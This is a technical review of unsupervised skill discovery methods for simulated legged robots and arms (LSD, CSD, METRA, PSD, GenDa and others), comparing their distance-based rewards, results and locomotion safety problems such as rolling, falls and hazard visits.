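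Because LSD's skills represent directions, they also work beyond the range seen in training. In the toy experiment with a moving point, LSD reached every goal in the three narrower ranges and 92% of goals in the widest, compared with 15% in the widest for DIAYN with both input restrictions. With LSD, unlike DIAYN, the agent only has to find the direction of the goal and keep going. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because LSD trained from random starting points and the restricted DIAYN from a fixed one. But plain DIAYN, when also trained from random starting points, reached only 5% of goals in the widest range.

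The same property makes slow skills hard to learn. The length of z doesn't affect which behaviour is best, so continuous LSD learns skills that travel as far as they can, whatever the length. *Divide, Discover, Deploy* (2025), a robotics paper, criticises this kind of objective for producing skills that move as fast as possible. Its alternative rewards a close match between the skill vector and the latent step, which brings back the target length that LSD had dropped.

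### Units, robot arms and images

Euclidean distance weights every number in the state vector equally, so the choice of units can decide which behaviour earns the most reward. Suppose each of Ant's eight joints can swing through one radian. Moving all of them from one end to the other changes the state by √8, or about 2.8, which is the most a change in pose can contribute. Walking three metres exceeds that, and the robot can keep walking until the episode ends. LSD finds locomotion, even though nobody specifies that position matters, because position can grow without the limits that joint angles have. But if the simulator recorded position in kilometres, walking ten metres would count for only 0.01, and the robot would earn more by changing its pose.

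Park and colleagues reduced this problem by normalising each dimension of the state, using its mean and standard deviation over 10,000 runs of a random policy. This is a sensible default, but it still involves a choice about what counts as far. A random policy moves the joints a lot but rarely moves the robot far, so dividing by these standard deviations probably scales up position relative to joint angles. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the skills still depend on the shape of the region the robot can reach in the normalised state space.

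Robot arms don't have a coordinate that can grow without limit. *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2023) tested LSD on three Fetch tasks, in which an arm can push, slide or pick up an object on a table. The gripper and the object move through the same kind of space, so moving the gripper alone already earns a large reward, and it is much easier than moving the object. Given the full state, LSD learned to move the arm but not the object. The 2022 experiments had reported good results on the same tasks, but there the method used only the object's state.

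Park and colleagues tried rescaling each dimension, dividing it either by its standard deviation under random behaviour or by a running estimate of how much it changes per step, but neither version learned to handle the objects. In a kitchen simulation with 13 possible tasks, LSD's 16 discrete skills completed two on average, while DIAYN's completed four. So outside open-floor environments, rewarding Euclidean distance has no clear advantage over rewarding distinguishability.

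Camera images cause a different problem. Suppose a black image contains a white square four pixels wide, with white counted as 1 and black as 0. If the square moves four pixels to the side, it no longer overlaps its old position, so 32 pixels change and the Euclidean distance between the two images is √32, or about 5.7. If the square moves 40 pixels, the distance is still 5.7. Beyond a very short range, the pixel distance shows that something has moved but not how far, which is the weakness the Wasserstein measure was supposed to remove.

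Real camera images are less extreme, and in the METRA experiments the coloured floor gave the robot a visual cue to its position. Park and colleagues report that LSD still failed to learn locomotion from images on Quadruped and Humanoid, although it learned to move on Ant and HalfCheetah when it received the state directly.

The reward can also be used with distances other than Euclidean distance. In the 2023 paper that introduced CSD, Park and colleagues prove that d in the constraint can be any non-negative function of two states, even one that breaks the usual rules for a distance. If d is large for a direct jump between two states but small for each step in a chain between them, the distance between the two states under φ can't exceed the sum of the steps. The effective distance is the smallest such sum over all routes between the states, counting each step in whichever direction gives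 the smaller value. CSD and METRA both keep LSD's reward and replace its distance.

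## Learning the distance function

Measuring distance in time avoids having to choose units. A robot that needs 40 steps to get from one state to another needs 40 whether the simulator records position in metres or kilometres, and whether the policy receives joint angles or camera images. *Dynamical Distance Learning for Semi-Supervised and Unsupervised Skill Discovery* introduced a method based on this idea in 2019 and tested it on simulated legged robots and a real robot hand.

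### Counting the steps a policy takes

Dynamical distance learning (DDL) trains a network to estimate how many steps the current policy takes to get from one state to another. Given two states from the same episode, at times i and j, the network learns to predict j − i. The policy then learns to reach a goal state, with a penalty at every step equal to the estimated distance to the goal.

In the unsupervised version, the goal is the recently visited state with the largest estimated distance from the start. While the robot practises reaching this goal, random variation in its actions carries it a little further, and the new state can become the next goal. This produced running gaits in simulation and kept a double pendulum balanced. DDL is a precursor of the later methods but not quite a skill discovery method itself, because its policy has no skill vector and pursues one goal at a time. The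 DDL behaviours that the 2019 paper compared with DIAYN's therefore had to come from separate training runs.

A person can choose the goals instead. A real robotic hand with nine joints learned to turn a valve by 180 degrees in eight hours, using 32 × 32 images. Ten times during the first four hours, a person looked at a few recent end states and picked the one closest to the desired result. The robot did about as well as one trained on a manually designed reward.

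The estimate is a safety concern because it counts only the episodes in which the robot arrived. *Dynamical Distance Learning* gives the example of a two-step path that sometimes ends in a trap and a three-step path that always works. The risky path has a distance of two however often it fails. DDL reduces the problem by adding up the penalty over the whole episode, so the robot receives a large total penalty if it gets stuck far from the goal. The estimate also depends on the policy. A slow policy makes every distance longer, so the network needs fresh data each time the policy changes.

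### CSD: rare transitions count as long

Controllability-aware Skill Discovery (CSD) bases distance on how rarely the robot produces a transition. It addresses LSD's failure to handle objects with a robot arm.

CSD trains a network on the policy's own transitions to predict the next state as a normal distribution q(s′|s), with mean μ(s) and covariance Σ(s). The distance is

d(s, s′) = (s′ − μ(s))ᵀ Σ(s)⁻¹ (s′ − μ(s)).

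Apart from a factor of two and a term that doesn't depend on s′, this distance equals −log q(s′|s), so unlikely transitions have large distances. Suppose the gripper usually lands within about 5 millimetres of its predicted position, and the object stays within 0.1 millimetres of its own because the arm rarely touches it. A deviation of 10 millimetres gives a distance of (10/5)² = 4 for the gripper and (10/0.1)² = 10,000 for the object. If the arm learns to push the object and the object's typical deviation grows to 5 millimetres, the object's distance also drops to 4. The largest rewards then come from whatever the robot still can't do. Units cancel in the division, so nobody has to rescale the state by hand.

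Any non-negative function can serve as d, even one like this formula that isn't a true distance, because φ can't place two states further apart than the shortest route between them, measured by d. If d is 10 from x to y, but 2 from x to w and 3 from w to y, then φ can place x and y at most 5 apart. The drawback is that even when d is large for a rare jump, a shorter route through other states limits how far apart φ can place the jump's two ends.

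In the CSD paper, Park and colleagues trained CSD, LSD, DIAYN and DADS on the three Fetch tasks for 80,000 episodes, with eight runs each and the full state as input. CSD learned to move the object in many directions in all three tasks. The other methods learned to move the arm but had little effect on the object. CSD's skills were also much more useful to a controller that had to bring the object to a goal position.

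When the researchers restricted the older methods' scoring networks to the object's coordinates, the best of these methods did about as well as CSD did without that restriction, so the learned distance roughly replaces choosing the coordinates by hand. They also trained LSD with CSD's optimisation procedure but kept the Euclidean distance, and it still didn't learn to handle objects, which suggests that CSD's advantage comes from the distance itself.

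In the kitchen simulation, CSD's skills completed about ten of the 13 tasks, compared with four for DIAYN, two for LSD and none for DADS. Park and colleagues tracked the learned distance during training. At around 4,000 episodes, the distance was large for sliding a cabinet door. It fell once the arm could slide the door, and the arm went on to lift the kettle and open the microwave.

CSD also covered more ground than the other three methods on Ant and HalfCheetah, and some of its skills rotated or flipped the robot. The flips are unsurprising, since a flip can be as rare as a good stride and the formula can't distinguish useful difficult movements from damaging ones. Park and colleagues did not test CSD on images, and they caution that it may miss slow movements.

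### METRA: the shortest time between two states

METRA goes back to counting steps, but uses the temporal distance, the smallest number of steps in which any policy could get from one state to the other. This solves the problem with the white square on a black image. If the square moves at most one pixel per step, shifts of 4 and 40 pixels have temporal distances of 4 and 40, even though both change the same number of pixels.

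Finding the shortest route between every pair of states would be hopeless for a legged robot. METRA avoids this by requiring only that

‖φ(s) − φ(s′)‖ ≤ 1 for all states s and s′ that are one step apart.

Suppose the shortest route from x to y takes 40 steps. Each step moves at most 1 unit in the latent space, so x and y can be at most 40 units apart there. Limiting each step therefore ensures that no latent distance exceeds the temporal distance. The converse also holds, because states one step apart have a temporal distance of 1. The program doesn't require estimates of long distances, which DDL trained a network to produce.

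The limit also explains why METRA's skills are fast. With a skill vector of length 1, the robot can earn a reward of at most 1 per step, or 200 in a 200-step episode. If it takes 100 steps to reach a place it could have reached in 50, it earns at most 50 for the trip, although the maximum for 100 steps is 100.

METRA enforces the limit with a Lagrange multiplier λ, a non-negative number that sets the price of breaking it. Training adjusts φ to maximise

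E[(φ(s′) − φ(s))ᵀz + λ · min(ε, 1 − ‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖²)],

and adjusts λ to minimise the part that contains it. A latent step of length 1.2 gives 1 − 1.44 = −0.44, which costs φ 0.44λ. While such steps are common, λ rises until φ shortens them. When all the steps are within the limit, λ falls, but only slowly, because ε caps the second factor at 0.001. The policy then trains on the usual reward, and the cycle repeats.

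Park and colleagues compare METRA to principal component analysis, which summarises data by keeping the few directions in which they vary most. METRA keeps the few dimensions along which states are furthest apart in time. Ant can change its leg pose in a few steps but needs far longer to cross the floor, so with two latent dimensions, φ does best to use both for position. The researchers prove the two methods equivalent only for a linear φ, a squared version of the objective and some further simplifying assumptions, so the comparison is mainly an aid to intuition. Still, it suggests that the reward barely depends on gait because φ leaves out details such as leg movements. This allows Quadruped to move by rolling.

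### The comparison with 11 other methods

Park and colleagues tested METRA on Ant and HalfCheetah with state inputs, and on Quadruped, Humanoid and Kitchen with camera images. They compared it with 11 other methods: four for skill discovery (DIAYN, DADS, CIC and LSD), six for exploration (including APS), and LEXA, which explores and separately trains a policy to reach given goals. They did not run DADS on images because predicting whole images would have taken too much computation, and they ran one exploration method only on images.

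METRA had better coverage than the other skill discovery methods in most environments over eight runs. It was the only method to learn locomotion from images on Quadruped and Humanoid, which the researchers believe no unsupervised method had done before. They then trained controllers on top of the skills for five tasks, with four runs each, and METRA was best or close to best on all five.

Park and colleagues compared METRA with the exploration methods on equal computing time, counting every square reached at any point in training. This count favours methods that visit different places at different times, but METRA still had the best coverage in most environments. Several exploration methods did reasonably well in Kitchen, where most methods reached the maximum score and the researchers had to switch to stricter measures. On the five goal-reaching tasks, LEXA did reasonably well on three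 but poorly on Ant and Humanoid. METRA did better than LEXA on all five, again over eight runs.

As with LSD, discrete skills gave METRA more variety, including a backflip and a static posture.

### What METRA's latent space leaves out

METRA measures latent distance as a straight-line length, which is the same in both directions, but the number of steps between two states can depend on the direction. If a robot takes 10 steps to fall over and 100 to get up, φ can place the upright and fallen states at most 10 apart. The limit would still be 10 if the robot could never get up. Park and colleagues consider this acceptable in their environments, where most transitions are easy to reverse, and suggest that later work replace the Euclidean length with one that depends on direction. The problem is probably worse for real robots, since some falls cause damage that no sequence of actions can undo.

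METRA also keeps the restriction to straight directions in latent space from the derivation of its reward. The agent's path on the floor can still curve because φ is nonlinear.

Training METRA uses a lot of simulated experience. It takes one gradient step for every 16 environment steps on Quadruped and Humanoid, one for every four in Kitchen, and one for every 32 on Ant (50 updates per 1,600 transitions). Collecting this much experience is practical in a fast simulator but difficult on a real robot. Park and colleagues mainly attribute the inefficiency to their use of plain soft actor-critic, and expect newer learning algorithms to reduce it.

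### The dispute over why METRA works

The METRA paper credits the Wasserstein measure for its results, whereas Zheng and colleagues explain them with mutual information. Their argument starts from a contrastive lower bound, which scores each latent step against the skill that produced it and against random skills z′:

E[(φ(s′) − φ(s))ᵀz] − E[log E_z′ exp((φ(s′) − φ(s))ᵀz′)].

The first term is METRA's own objective. The second penalises latent steps that also match random skills. For a short latent step of length ℓ, with skill vectors spread evenly over a sphere in D dimensions, this penalty is approximately ℓ²/(2D). METRA's multiplier also penalises squared length, so the two objectives are similar. For a step of length 1 in two dimensions, the exact penalty is 0.236 and the approximation gives 0.25, but the approximation gets worse for longer steps.

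In this argument, METRA's limit applies to the average squared length, because the algorithm uses a single λ for all pairs of states. Zheng and colleagues tested this on Ant after 20 million environment steps. Over 10,000 transitions, the squared length averaged 0.9884, close to the predicted 1, but individual values were spread out.

The derivation ignores the cap ε because it is small. However, with a smaller cap, short latent steps can do less to offset long ones, so in principle a cap of 0.001 brings METRA closer to a limit on every pair. The measured spread suggests that training doesn't achieve this.

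The two sides are closer on how to train the policy. METRA's reward contains only the first term of the bound and leaves out the second, which is the one that Zheng and colleagues believe discourages exploration. They interpret METRA's reward as a lower bound on an information bottleneck,

I(S,S′;Z) − I(S,S′;φ(S′) − φ(S)),

which favours transitions that reveal the skill while limiting how much the latent step reveals about the transition.

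They ran three tests on Ant, with ten runs each. In the first, training METRA's φ on the contrastive bound instead of its usual objective gave the same coverage. In the second, their own method, contrastive successor features (CSF), failed to discover skills when they put the second term back into the reward. In the third, performance collapsed when they replaced the inner product between the latent step and the skill with other formulas.

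CSF needs no Lagrange multiplier, but multiplying the second term by five when training φ improved its performance. CSF and METRA performed about equally overall, though METRA was slightly better at reaching goals with Humanoid.

The first test is good evidence that the Wasserstein derivation isn't needed to train φ. The second supports METRA's practical claim that mutual information alone is a poor reward for the policy. CSF also largely keeps temporal distance, because it penalises the latent length of each environment step, regardless of how many pixels change. The remaining disagreement is mostly about which theory best describes the training of φ. It matters little for gaits, since neither version has a term for how the robot moves.

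### Choosing the rhythm of a movement

METRA's straight latent directions don't represent cycles such as a stride. *Periodic Skill Discovery* (Park, Cho and colleagues, 2025, a different group from METRA's) replaces the direction of travel with a period. Its policy, π(a|s,L), receives a whole number L and should repeat its behaviour every 2L steps.

Periodic Skill Discovery (PSD) trains an encoder to place states on a circle of diameter L. States L steps apart should be on opposite sides, and consecutive states should be at most L·sin(π/(2L)) apart, the side length of a regular polygon with 2L corners. This polygon has 10 corners and sides of 1.55 for L = 5, and 40 corners and sides of 1.57 for L = 20. Because the sides are almost the same length, the larger circle takes about four times as many steps to complete.

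The reward is exp(−κΔ²), where κ is a positive constant and Δ is the difference between the actual and target lengths of the latent step. It reaches its maximum of 1 when the lengths match. A robot that moves too fast through the latent space gets less reward, whereas under METRA it would get more. When the robot performs well at the limits of the current range of periods, the program widens that range, so nobody has to know in advance which periods the robot can manage.

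With L = 20, Ant completed about five cycles in 200 steps, as intended. Park and colleagues took 16 skills from each method and measured the frequencies in their movements. PSD's skills covered a wide range, while those of METRA and CSD tended to fall in narrow bands. This supports their claim that METRA strongly favours fast movements and does not reward variation in their timing.

The robot can earn PSD's reward by repeating a movement on the spot, so the researchers added a reward for forward speed to all the methods to test the skills on tasks that required travel. The controllers had to make HalfCheetah or Walker2D, a two-dimensional robot with two legs, jump hurdles or cross ground with varying friction. The table gives average returns over ten runs, with the reported spread.

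| Task | DIAYN | CSD | METRA | PSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, hurdles | 0.6 ± 0.5 | 0.8 ± 0.6 | 1.9 ± 0.8 | 3.8 ± 2.0 |
| Walker2D, hurdles | 2.6 ± 0.5 | 4.1 ± 1.3 | 3.1 ± 0.5 | 5.4 ± 1.4 |
| HalfCheetah, friction | 13.2 ± 3.4 | 12.5 ± 3.8 | 30.1 ± 13.1 | 43.4 ± 19.1 |
| Walker2D, friction | 4.6 ± 1.2 | 5.3 ± 0.3 | 5.2 ± 1.6 | 8.7 ± 1.7 |

PSD has the highest average on every task, although the spreads are wide on HalfCheetah. The results show that a choice of rhythms is useful, but because of the speed reward, they don't show that PSD discovers how to travel by itself.

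To remove the need for a speed reward, Park and colleagues added METRA's reward to PSD's and trained one policy on both z and L. Plots of the robots' paths and frequencies indicate that z then controls direction and L controls rhythm. L gives an engineer some control over the timing of a robot's movements, but not over other aspects of how it moves. PSD does not discourage rolling, for example, because a steady roll is also periodic.

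### Learning from fewer steps

*Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL* (Park, Oh and colleagues, July 2026), from a third group, offers another explanation for METRA's low number of gradient steps, which is that the skill labels in the replay buffer go out of date. As φ and the policy change, the skill vector stored with a transition comes to stand for a different behaviour. Extra gradient steps then fit the networks more closely to wrong labels.

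Their method, GenDa, builds on METRA and replaces these labels. For each stored episode, it computes a new skill vector,

z = (φ(s_T) − φ(s₀)) / ‖φ(s_T) − φ(s₀)‖,

so the label matches the direction in which the episode went according to a slowly updated copy of φ. If an episode began as an attempt to go north but φ now maps it as going east, GenDa uses it as an example of going east. By itself this would allow a shortcut, since φ could map every episode to the same direction and all the labels would agree. GenDa therefore adds a penalty that spreads the directions out. The policy trains on a mixture of the original labels, the new ones and labels computed from shorter segments of the episode.

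GenDa's second change is to the policy's input. METRA's policy receives the robot's position on the floor, and Park and colleagues show that the same skill can produce a different path when the robot starts somewhere new. GenDa gives the policy a compressed version of the state that leaves out what φ already captures. Since φ mostly captures position, the compressed version mostly describes the robot's body. This is similar to hiding the x-y coordinates by hand, but it also works with images.

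METRA and CSF became unstable on Humanoid with more gradient steps per environment step, while GenDa benefited from the extra updates. Over four runs, GenDa also had the best coverage in every environment tested. One of these environments was Dog, a simulated body with 226 state variables and 38 action variables, where METRA and CSF failed to learn meaningful skills.

The researchers then trained controllers to reach goals using the frozen skills. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded.

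| Task | CSF | METRA | GenDa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, fixed start | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.83 |
| Humanoid, random start | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.68 |
| Humanoid, hard maze | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.41 |
| Quadruped, fixed start | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Quadruped, random start | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.35 |
| Dog, fixed start | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.55 |
| Humanoid from images, fixed start | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| Quadruped from images, fixed start | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.64 |

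The largest improvements on Humanoid and Quadruped come with random starts, and the compressed input seems to be the main reason. When Park and colleagues removed the compressed input on Quadruped, the skills still covered a lot of ground but did badly from random starts. When they removed the new labels instead, skill learning slowed down. With a fixed start, METRA's skills are about as good as GenDa's on Quadruped, so skills can reach high coverage in training and still work only near where the robot learned them.

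The compressed input also helped when the floor's appearance changed. On Quadruped with images, GenDa kept 81% of its coverage on floors of a single colour and 62% on new colour gradients. Without the compressed input it kept 41% and 23%.

Park and colleagues also claim that GenDa matches the final performance of earlier methods with a fifth of the interaction. The table they cite compares GenDa after 2 million steps only with GenDa after 10 million. On Humanoid, its success rate after 2 million steps was 0.73 from a fixed start and 0.77 from random starts. Both are higher than the METRA and CSF scores above, so the claim is plausible if those methods trained for the full 10 million steps. The saving is smaller on harder tasks, since GenDa's success rate in the hard maze was only 0.14 after 2 million steps.

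GenDa keeps METRA's bias toward large movements, which Park and colleagues say hinders the small, precise movements needed to handle objects. They suggest addressing this with a PSD-style control over movement size.

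## Why distance alone produces rolling, falling and visits to hazards

LSD, CSD and METRA use different distances, but all three reward a skill for how far it goes, not for how it gets there. The resulting behaviours depend on the robot, its inputs and the type of skill vector.

### What the robots did

The first three rows below come from the 2022 LSD experiments by Park and colleagues, and the last two from the METRA runs by Kim and colleagues.

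| Method | Robot and input | Skill vector | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSD | Ant, state | Continuous | Travel in nearly every direction |
| LSD | Ant, state | 16 discrete skills | Five locomotion skills, six rotations, three poses, two flips |
| LSD | HalfCheetah, state | Discrete | Running in several postures, rolling forwards and backwards, poses |
| METRA | Quadruped, state | Continuous | Mostly rolling |
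| METRA | Cheetah and Quadruped, images | Continuous | Travel across both the safe and the hazardous half of the floor |

The rolling and the hazard visits come from separate experiments with different inputs. Kim and colleagues used camera images and a coloured floor for the hazard test, which measured where the robot went. They avoided that set-up when studying how the robot moved, because a network that judges behaviour from images could rely on the floor colours instead of the body. Without the colours, however, METRA can't learn diverse behaviours from images. In the METRA paper, Quadruped also learned locomotion from images, but coverage doesn't measure how much of that movement was upright.

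Discrete skills tend to add more unusual movements. With them, METRA learned a backflip and a static posture as well as locomotion. Park and colleagues varied the size of METRA's skill space on Ant and HalfCheetah, from one to four continuous dimensions and from two to 24 discrete skills. The skills generally became more diverse as the space grew, which gives an engineer more behaviours to choose from but also more to check.

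### Do these methods stop at standing?

Kim and colleagues write in their abstract that current skill discovery methods can learn to stand but struggle to walk or run. On their project page, they give DIAYN and LSD as examples of methods that learn to stand, and METRA and RND (an exploration method that rewards unfamiliar states) as examples of tripping and rolling.

The claim fits DIAYN's poses on Ant, but it describes LSD poorly. With LSD, Ant travelled far across the floor and Humanoid learned to walk or run. The claim has some basis for LSD, which failed to learn locomotion from images and produced a few discrete skills that were poses. But Kim and colleagues did not include LSD in their comparison.

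In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the robots that stood still were trained with SMERL and DGPO, two methods that combine a task reward with a bonus for distinguishable skills. The Quadruped robot stood upright at its starting point and barely moved. Kim and colleagues suspect that the mutual-information objective caused this, which is plausible given DIAYN's record.

However, both methods were guided by a reward at every step from a network trained to tell desirable from undesirable movement. SMERL also adds its diversity bonus only when the total reward from that network is close to the best that a single policy achieved. An upright, motionless robot may have resembled the desirable examples closely enough to receive some reward. The result is therefore weaker evidence about unsupervised mutual-information methods than it first appears.

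Distance objectives don't guarantee walking either. In the GenDa experiments, METRA failed to learn meaningful skills on the simulated Dog, which has many more joints than Ant. On the evidence so far, several mutual-information methods generally get no further than standing, while distance-maximising methods usually produce movement but don't specify what kind.

### No term for posture or damage

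METRA's reward depends on latent displacement, so if φ mostly tracks position, a run and a roll that cover the same ground in the same number of steps receive the same reward. The policy may well receive the body's orientation as an input, but orientation has almost no effect on the reward.

The reward design in *Constrained Skill Discovery* gives an idea of what is missing. The researchers behind it deployed their learned policy on a real ANYmal, a four-legged robot, and added several ordinary locomotion terms to the skill reward:

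- a level body and a normal body height
- low energy use and smooth movement
- enough time in the air for each foot, which prevents very rapid stepping
- a penalty for unwanted contact

A rolling robot would lose reward on at least the first and last of these, because its body tilts, drops and hits the ground.

The researchers describe the terms as a slight bias towards movements that won't damage the hardware. They also say the terms are needed only to make the motion smoother and better looking, because the robot still learned diverse behaviours without them. But the test without the terms measured diversity, so it doesn't show that the resulting movements would be safe on a real ANYmal.

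These penalty terms can also discourage movement. In the ANYmal experiments, they made the robot tend to stay still rather than move very dynamically. This was useful there because the skill reward had no other protection against excessive speed. However, larger penalties could stop the rolling but leave a robot that just stands.

High speed is a separate hazard, because an upright gait can still be unsafe if the robot can't stop or turn in time. *Constrained Skill Discovery* criticises LSD and METRA for learning movements too aggressive for most robot hardware.

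For some robots, turning over can count as distance. In the standard simulation, HalfCheetah's body angle is a running total, so ten somersaults change it by about 63 radians, far more than any leg joint can turn. A distance based on the full state can therefore keep growing as the robot tumbles, which may be one reason LSD's discrete HalfCheetah skills included rolling in both directions.

### A fall doesn't end the episode

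Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 per step and falls after 50 steps of a 200-step episode. With early termination, it loses the 150 it could still have earned. Without early termination, it can keep moving along the ground. If it rolls at a third of its earlier speed, it earns another 50, and if it rolls at its earlier speed, the fall doesn't reduce its total reward.

Park and colleagues left early termination out of their METRA tests because they count it as prior knowledge. To use it, an engineer has to decide which states are failures. Leaving it out makes the test of unsupervised learning fairer, but it also removes a common deterrent to falling. If the episode ended whenever the robot's trunk touched the floor, the robot could never learn to travel long distances by rolling.

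Early termination would not be a reliable deterrent for METRA, though. The reward is negative whenever the robot moves against its skill vector, which happens often early in training. If the robot would earn a negative total over the rest of an episode, it does better by falling to end the episode. A small bonus for every step survived, like the one in most of the Humanoid runs with LSD, can offset this, but it is one more thing the engineer has to choose.

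A fall reduces the robot's total reward if it can't move afterwards. A robot that falls at step 50 loses up to 150 in reward, and one that falls at step 190 loses at most 10. METRA therefore gives the robot some reason to avoid becoming stuck, but the penalty depends on how much of the episode is left, not on the cost of repairing a broken leg.

### A hazard is one more place to reach

METRA draws its continuous skill vectors evenly from all directions, and each skill earns the most reward by going as far as possible in its direction. If φ reproduces the floor plan and everything to the left of the start is hazardous, about half of the skills lead into the hazard. The agent would lose reward on all of those skills if it avoided the hazard.

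In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, the hazard was only a label. Crossing to the left had no physical effect on the robot, and METRA had no information about the boundary. The result shows, unsurprisingly, that METRA doesn't avoid a hazard it has no information about, but not how it would behave around a hazard with physical effects.

Kim and colleagues give pitfalls and private property as examples of places a robot should avoid. A pit that traps the robot stops it from earning more reward, so a skill heading that way would earn more by going around it. METRA could learn this from experience if the policy's inputs show where the pit is, but the robot would have to fall in several times first. Even then, it might cross the edge of the pit if that route were quicker and it usually got through.

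In the simulator, private property is ordinary ground that doesn't slow the robot down, so no amount of practice would teach METRA to stay off it. The same applies to a fragile carpet or a corridor where people walk, unless the simulator includes the consequences and the reward accounts for them.

### Why rolling can come before running

Kim and colleagues found that upright running covered more ground than METRA's rolling. Running was therefore the better solution under METRA's own objective, so the lack of a posture term in that objective can't fully explain why the robot rolled. METRA must also have failed to find the faster gait, probably in part because coordinated strides are rare in early training data and φ can learn distances only from transitions the robot has produced.

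Suppose, for illustration, that rolling covers 0.02 metres per step and running covers 0.06. Let φ be linear in position, φ(x) = kx, and let the skill be z = +1.

While the replay buffer contains only rolling, the limit of one latent unit per step allows k to rise to 50. Rolling then earns 0.02 × 50 = 1 per step, which is already the maximum under the limit. Nothing in the reward indicates that a faster gait exists.

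If the robot then happens to take a running step, that step earns 0.06 × 50 = 3. It also breaks the limit, so training reduces k to about 16.7, where running earns 1 per step and rolling earns only a third as much.

| Stage | k | Reward for a rolling step | Reward for a running step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only rolling in the buffer | 50 | 1 | 3, when the first one occurs |
| After φ has adjusted to running | 16.7 | 0.33 | 1 |

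In practice, φ may adjust more slowly. If the limit applies only to the average squared length, as Zheng and colleagues argue, and running makes up a tenth of the buffer, k falls only to about 37 and rolling still earns about 0.75 per step. But running earns three times as much as rolling at any value of k, so the policy has a strong incentive to run once running appears in its data.

Running is hard to reach from rolling. A slightly faster roll is easy to find and earns more reward immediately. At k = 50, a roll of 0.021 metres per step earns 1.05. To start running, the robot has to stop rolling, get onto its feet and take some clumsy steps. If those steps cover 0.005 metres each, each earns 0.25, so the robot earns less reward while it learns the better gait.

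Even a lucky episode of running has little influence at first. Its 200 steps would be 0.02% of a full buffer of one million transitions. If each update samples 256 transitions, training would draw one of those steps about once every 20 updates. The policy could easily go back to rolling before it had learned much from the episode.

METRA rewards a faster gait only once the robot has sampled it. Better exploration or longer training could solve this part of the problem, but neither would make METRA reward staying upright. If running and tumbling both cover 0.06 metres per step, they earn the same reward, and if tumbling covers 0.07 metres instead, it earns more.

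### Falls that can't be undone

The shortest time between two states can depend on the direction of travel. *Adversarial Intrinsic Motivation for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) classes this kind of distance as a quasimetric, which has the usual properties of a distance except symmetry. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) gives a definition for environments without randomness:

d*(s, g) = the smallest number of actions that takes the robot from s to g, or ∞ if it can't get there.

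If a robot can fall in 10 steps but can never get up, d* is 10 from standing to fallen and infinite from fallen to standing. METRA's latent distance is symmetric, so it can't represent both values. It also can't exceed the smaller one, so a permanent fall looks like a short movement that the robot could reverse.

An asymmetric distance could distinguish falling from getting up. *Learning The Minimum Action Distance* (2025) reviews three ways to build one: a simple formula based on rectified linear units, Wide Norm, and Interval Quasimetric Embedding. As a toy example, suppose there is a single latent coordinate, and each unit moved down adds 1 to the distance while each unit moved up adds 10. A fall of 10 units then has a distance of 10, and getting back up has a distance of 100.

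An asymmetric distance would describe falls more accurately, but it probably wouldn't prevent them, because METRA rewards the outward movement and falling still takes 10 steps. Rewarding the return distance instead would be worse, because the states that are hardest to leave would earn the most reward. To discourage permanent falls, the reward needs a separate penalty for reaching states from which the robot can't easily recover.

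The problem can also be hard to see in simulation. The simulator resets the robot before every episode, so even a fall it can't recover from lasts only until the episode ends. Simulated robots also don't usually break on landing, so they may need only a few steps to return to their earlier pose after an impact that would break a real robot's motor.

### Unsafe skills and unsafe training

A robot can learn safe skills through unsafe practice. If all the practice takes place in a simulator, falls do no damage and only the finished skills matter. On a real robot, falls during practice also matter because they can cause damage.

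This is a serious concern because training takes so long. In the 2022 experiments, Park and colleagues trained Ant for two million episodes of up to 200 steps each, or up to 400 million steps in total. At 20 steps per second, 400 million steps would take a real robot about 230 days of continuous movement. If the robot fell in only 1% of the episodes, it would fall 20,000 times.

Training on hardware is rare, but *Constrained Skill Discovery* cites work that trained a real quadruped with a more data-efficient version of DADS. For a robot trained this way, a method that only improves the finished skills would leave much of the risk in place.

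Guiding the reward doesn't remove this risk, because the robot usually has to do something unsafe before it receives a low reward for it. Kim and colleagues observed a related problem in a variant of their method where the guidance took effect only after φ had trained for a while. The robot's running score dropped early in training, and the robot took a long time to stand up again, which was harmless in simulation but would have left a real robot on the floor during that time.

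Good results at the end of training don't rule out dangerous behaviour either. Kim and colleagues and METRA both measured coverage with 48 runs, one for each sampled skill. If each run had a 1% chance of a dangerous fall, 48 independent runs would pass without one about 62% of the time. The runs also left out the random variation the policy uses in training, so they may have missed some of the accidents that happen there.

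A higher-level controller also adds risk because it can switch skills while the robot is mid-stride or off balance, and a skill that is safe from a standing start may not be safe from there. In the GenDa experiments, METRA's Humanoid skills could perform badly from unfamiliar starting points. The experiments measured missed goals, not falls, but they suggest that engineers should test skills in combination as well as separately.

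### When a roll is useful

Some tasks call for flips. In one of the LSD tests by Park and colleagues, Ant had to turn or flip its body to within about 66 degrees of a random orientation. Some of the targets had the robot roughly upside down, so a skill set without flips would have been at a disadvantage. A controller using LSD's 16 discrete skills did better than controllers using skills from DIAYN or DADS.

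Other movements look like failures when viewed apart from a task. In *Unsupervised Skill Discovery as Exploration for Learning Agile Locomotion*, a simulated Unitree A1, a small four-legged robot, had to leap across a 48-centimetre gap, climb onto a 25-centimetre platform and crawl through an opening 29 centimetres high. With METRA as its exploration method, the robot solved all three tasks and needed less training than with the alternatives. Performance on the obstacle course determined which movements were worth keeping, so the result supports exploring with unusual movements more than it supports using METRA's skills unchanged.

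In the crawling task, a fixed posture rule such as a reward for normal body height would discourage the robot from lowering its body, which it has to do to get through the opening. Climbing similarly requires the body to tilt. Such rules make sense for a robot that only walks on flat floors, but they could hinder one that has to cross rubble.

For humanoid robots, the range of acceptable postures can be even wider. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) tests a simulated humanoid on 45 reward-based tasks, including eight crawling tasks, a handstand and several that involve sitting, lying down or doing the splits. A safety rule that counted any trunk contact with the floor as a fall would rule out some of these.

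METRA's rolling on Quadruped was slower than running and could have damaged a real robot. Rolling can also be useful, since a robot that has landed on its back may need to roll to get up, but the same roll could crush a camera mounted on top. Distance alone doesn't show whether a roll is useful or harmful, so someone who knows the robot and its job has to supply that information.

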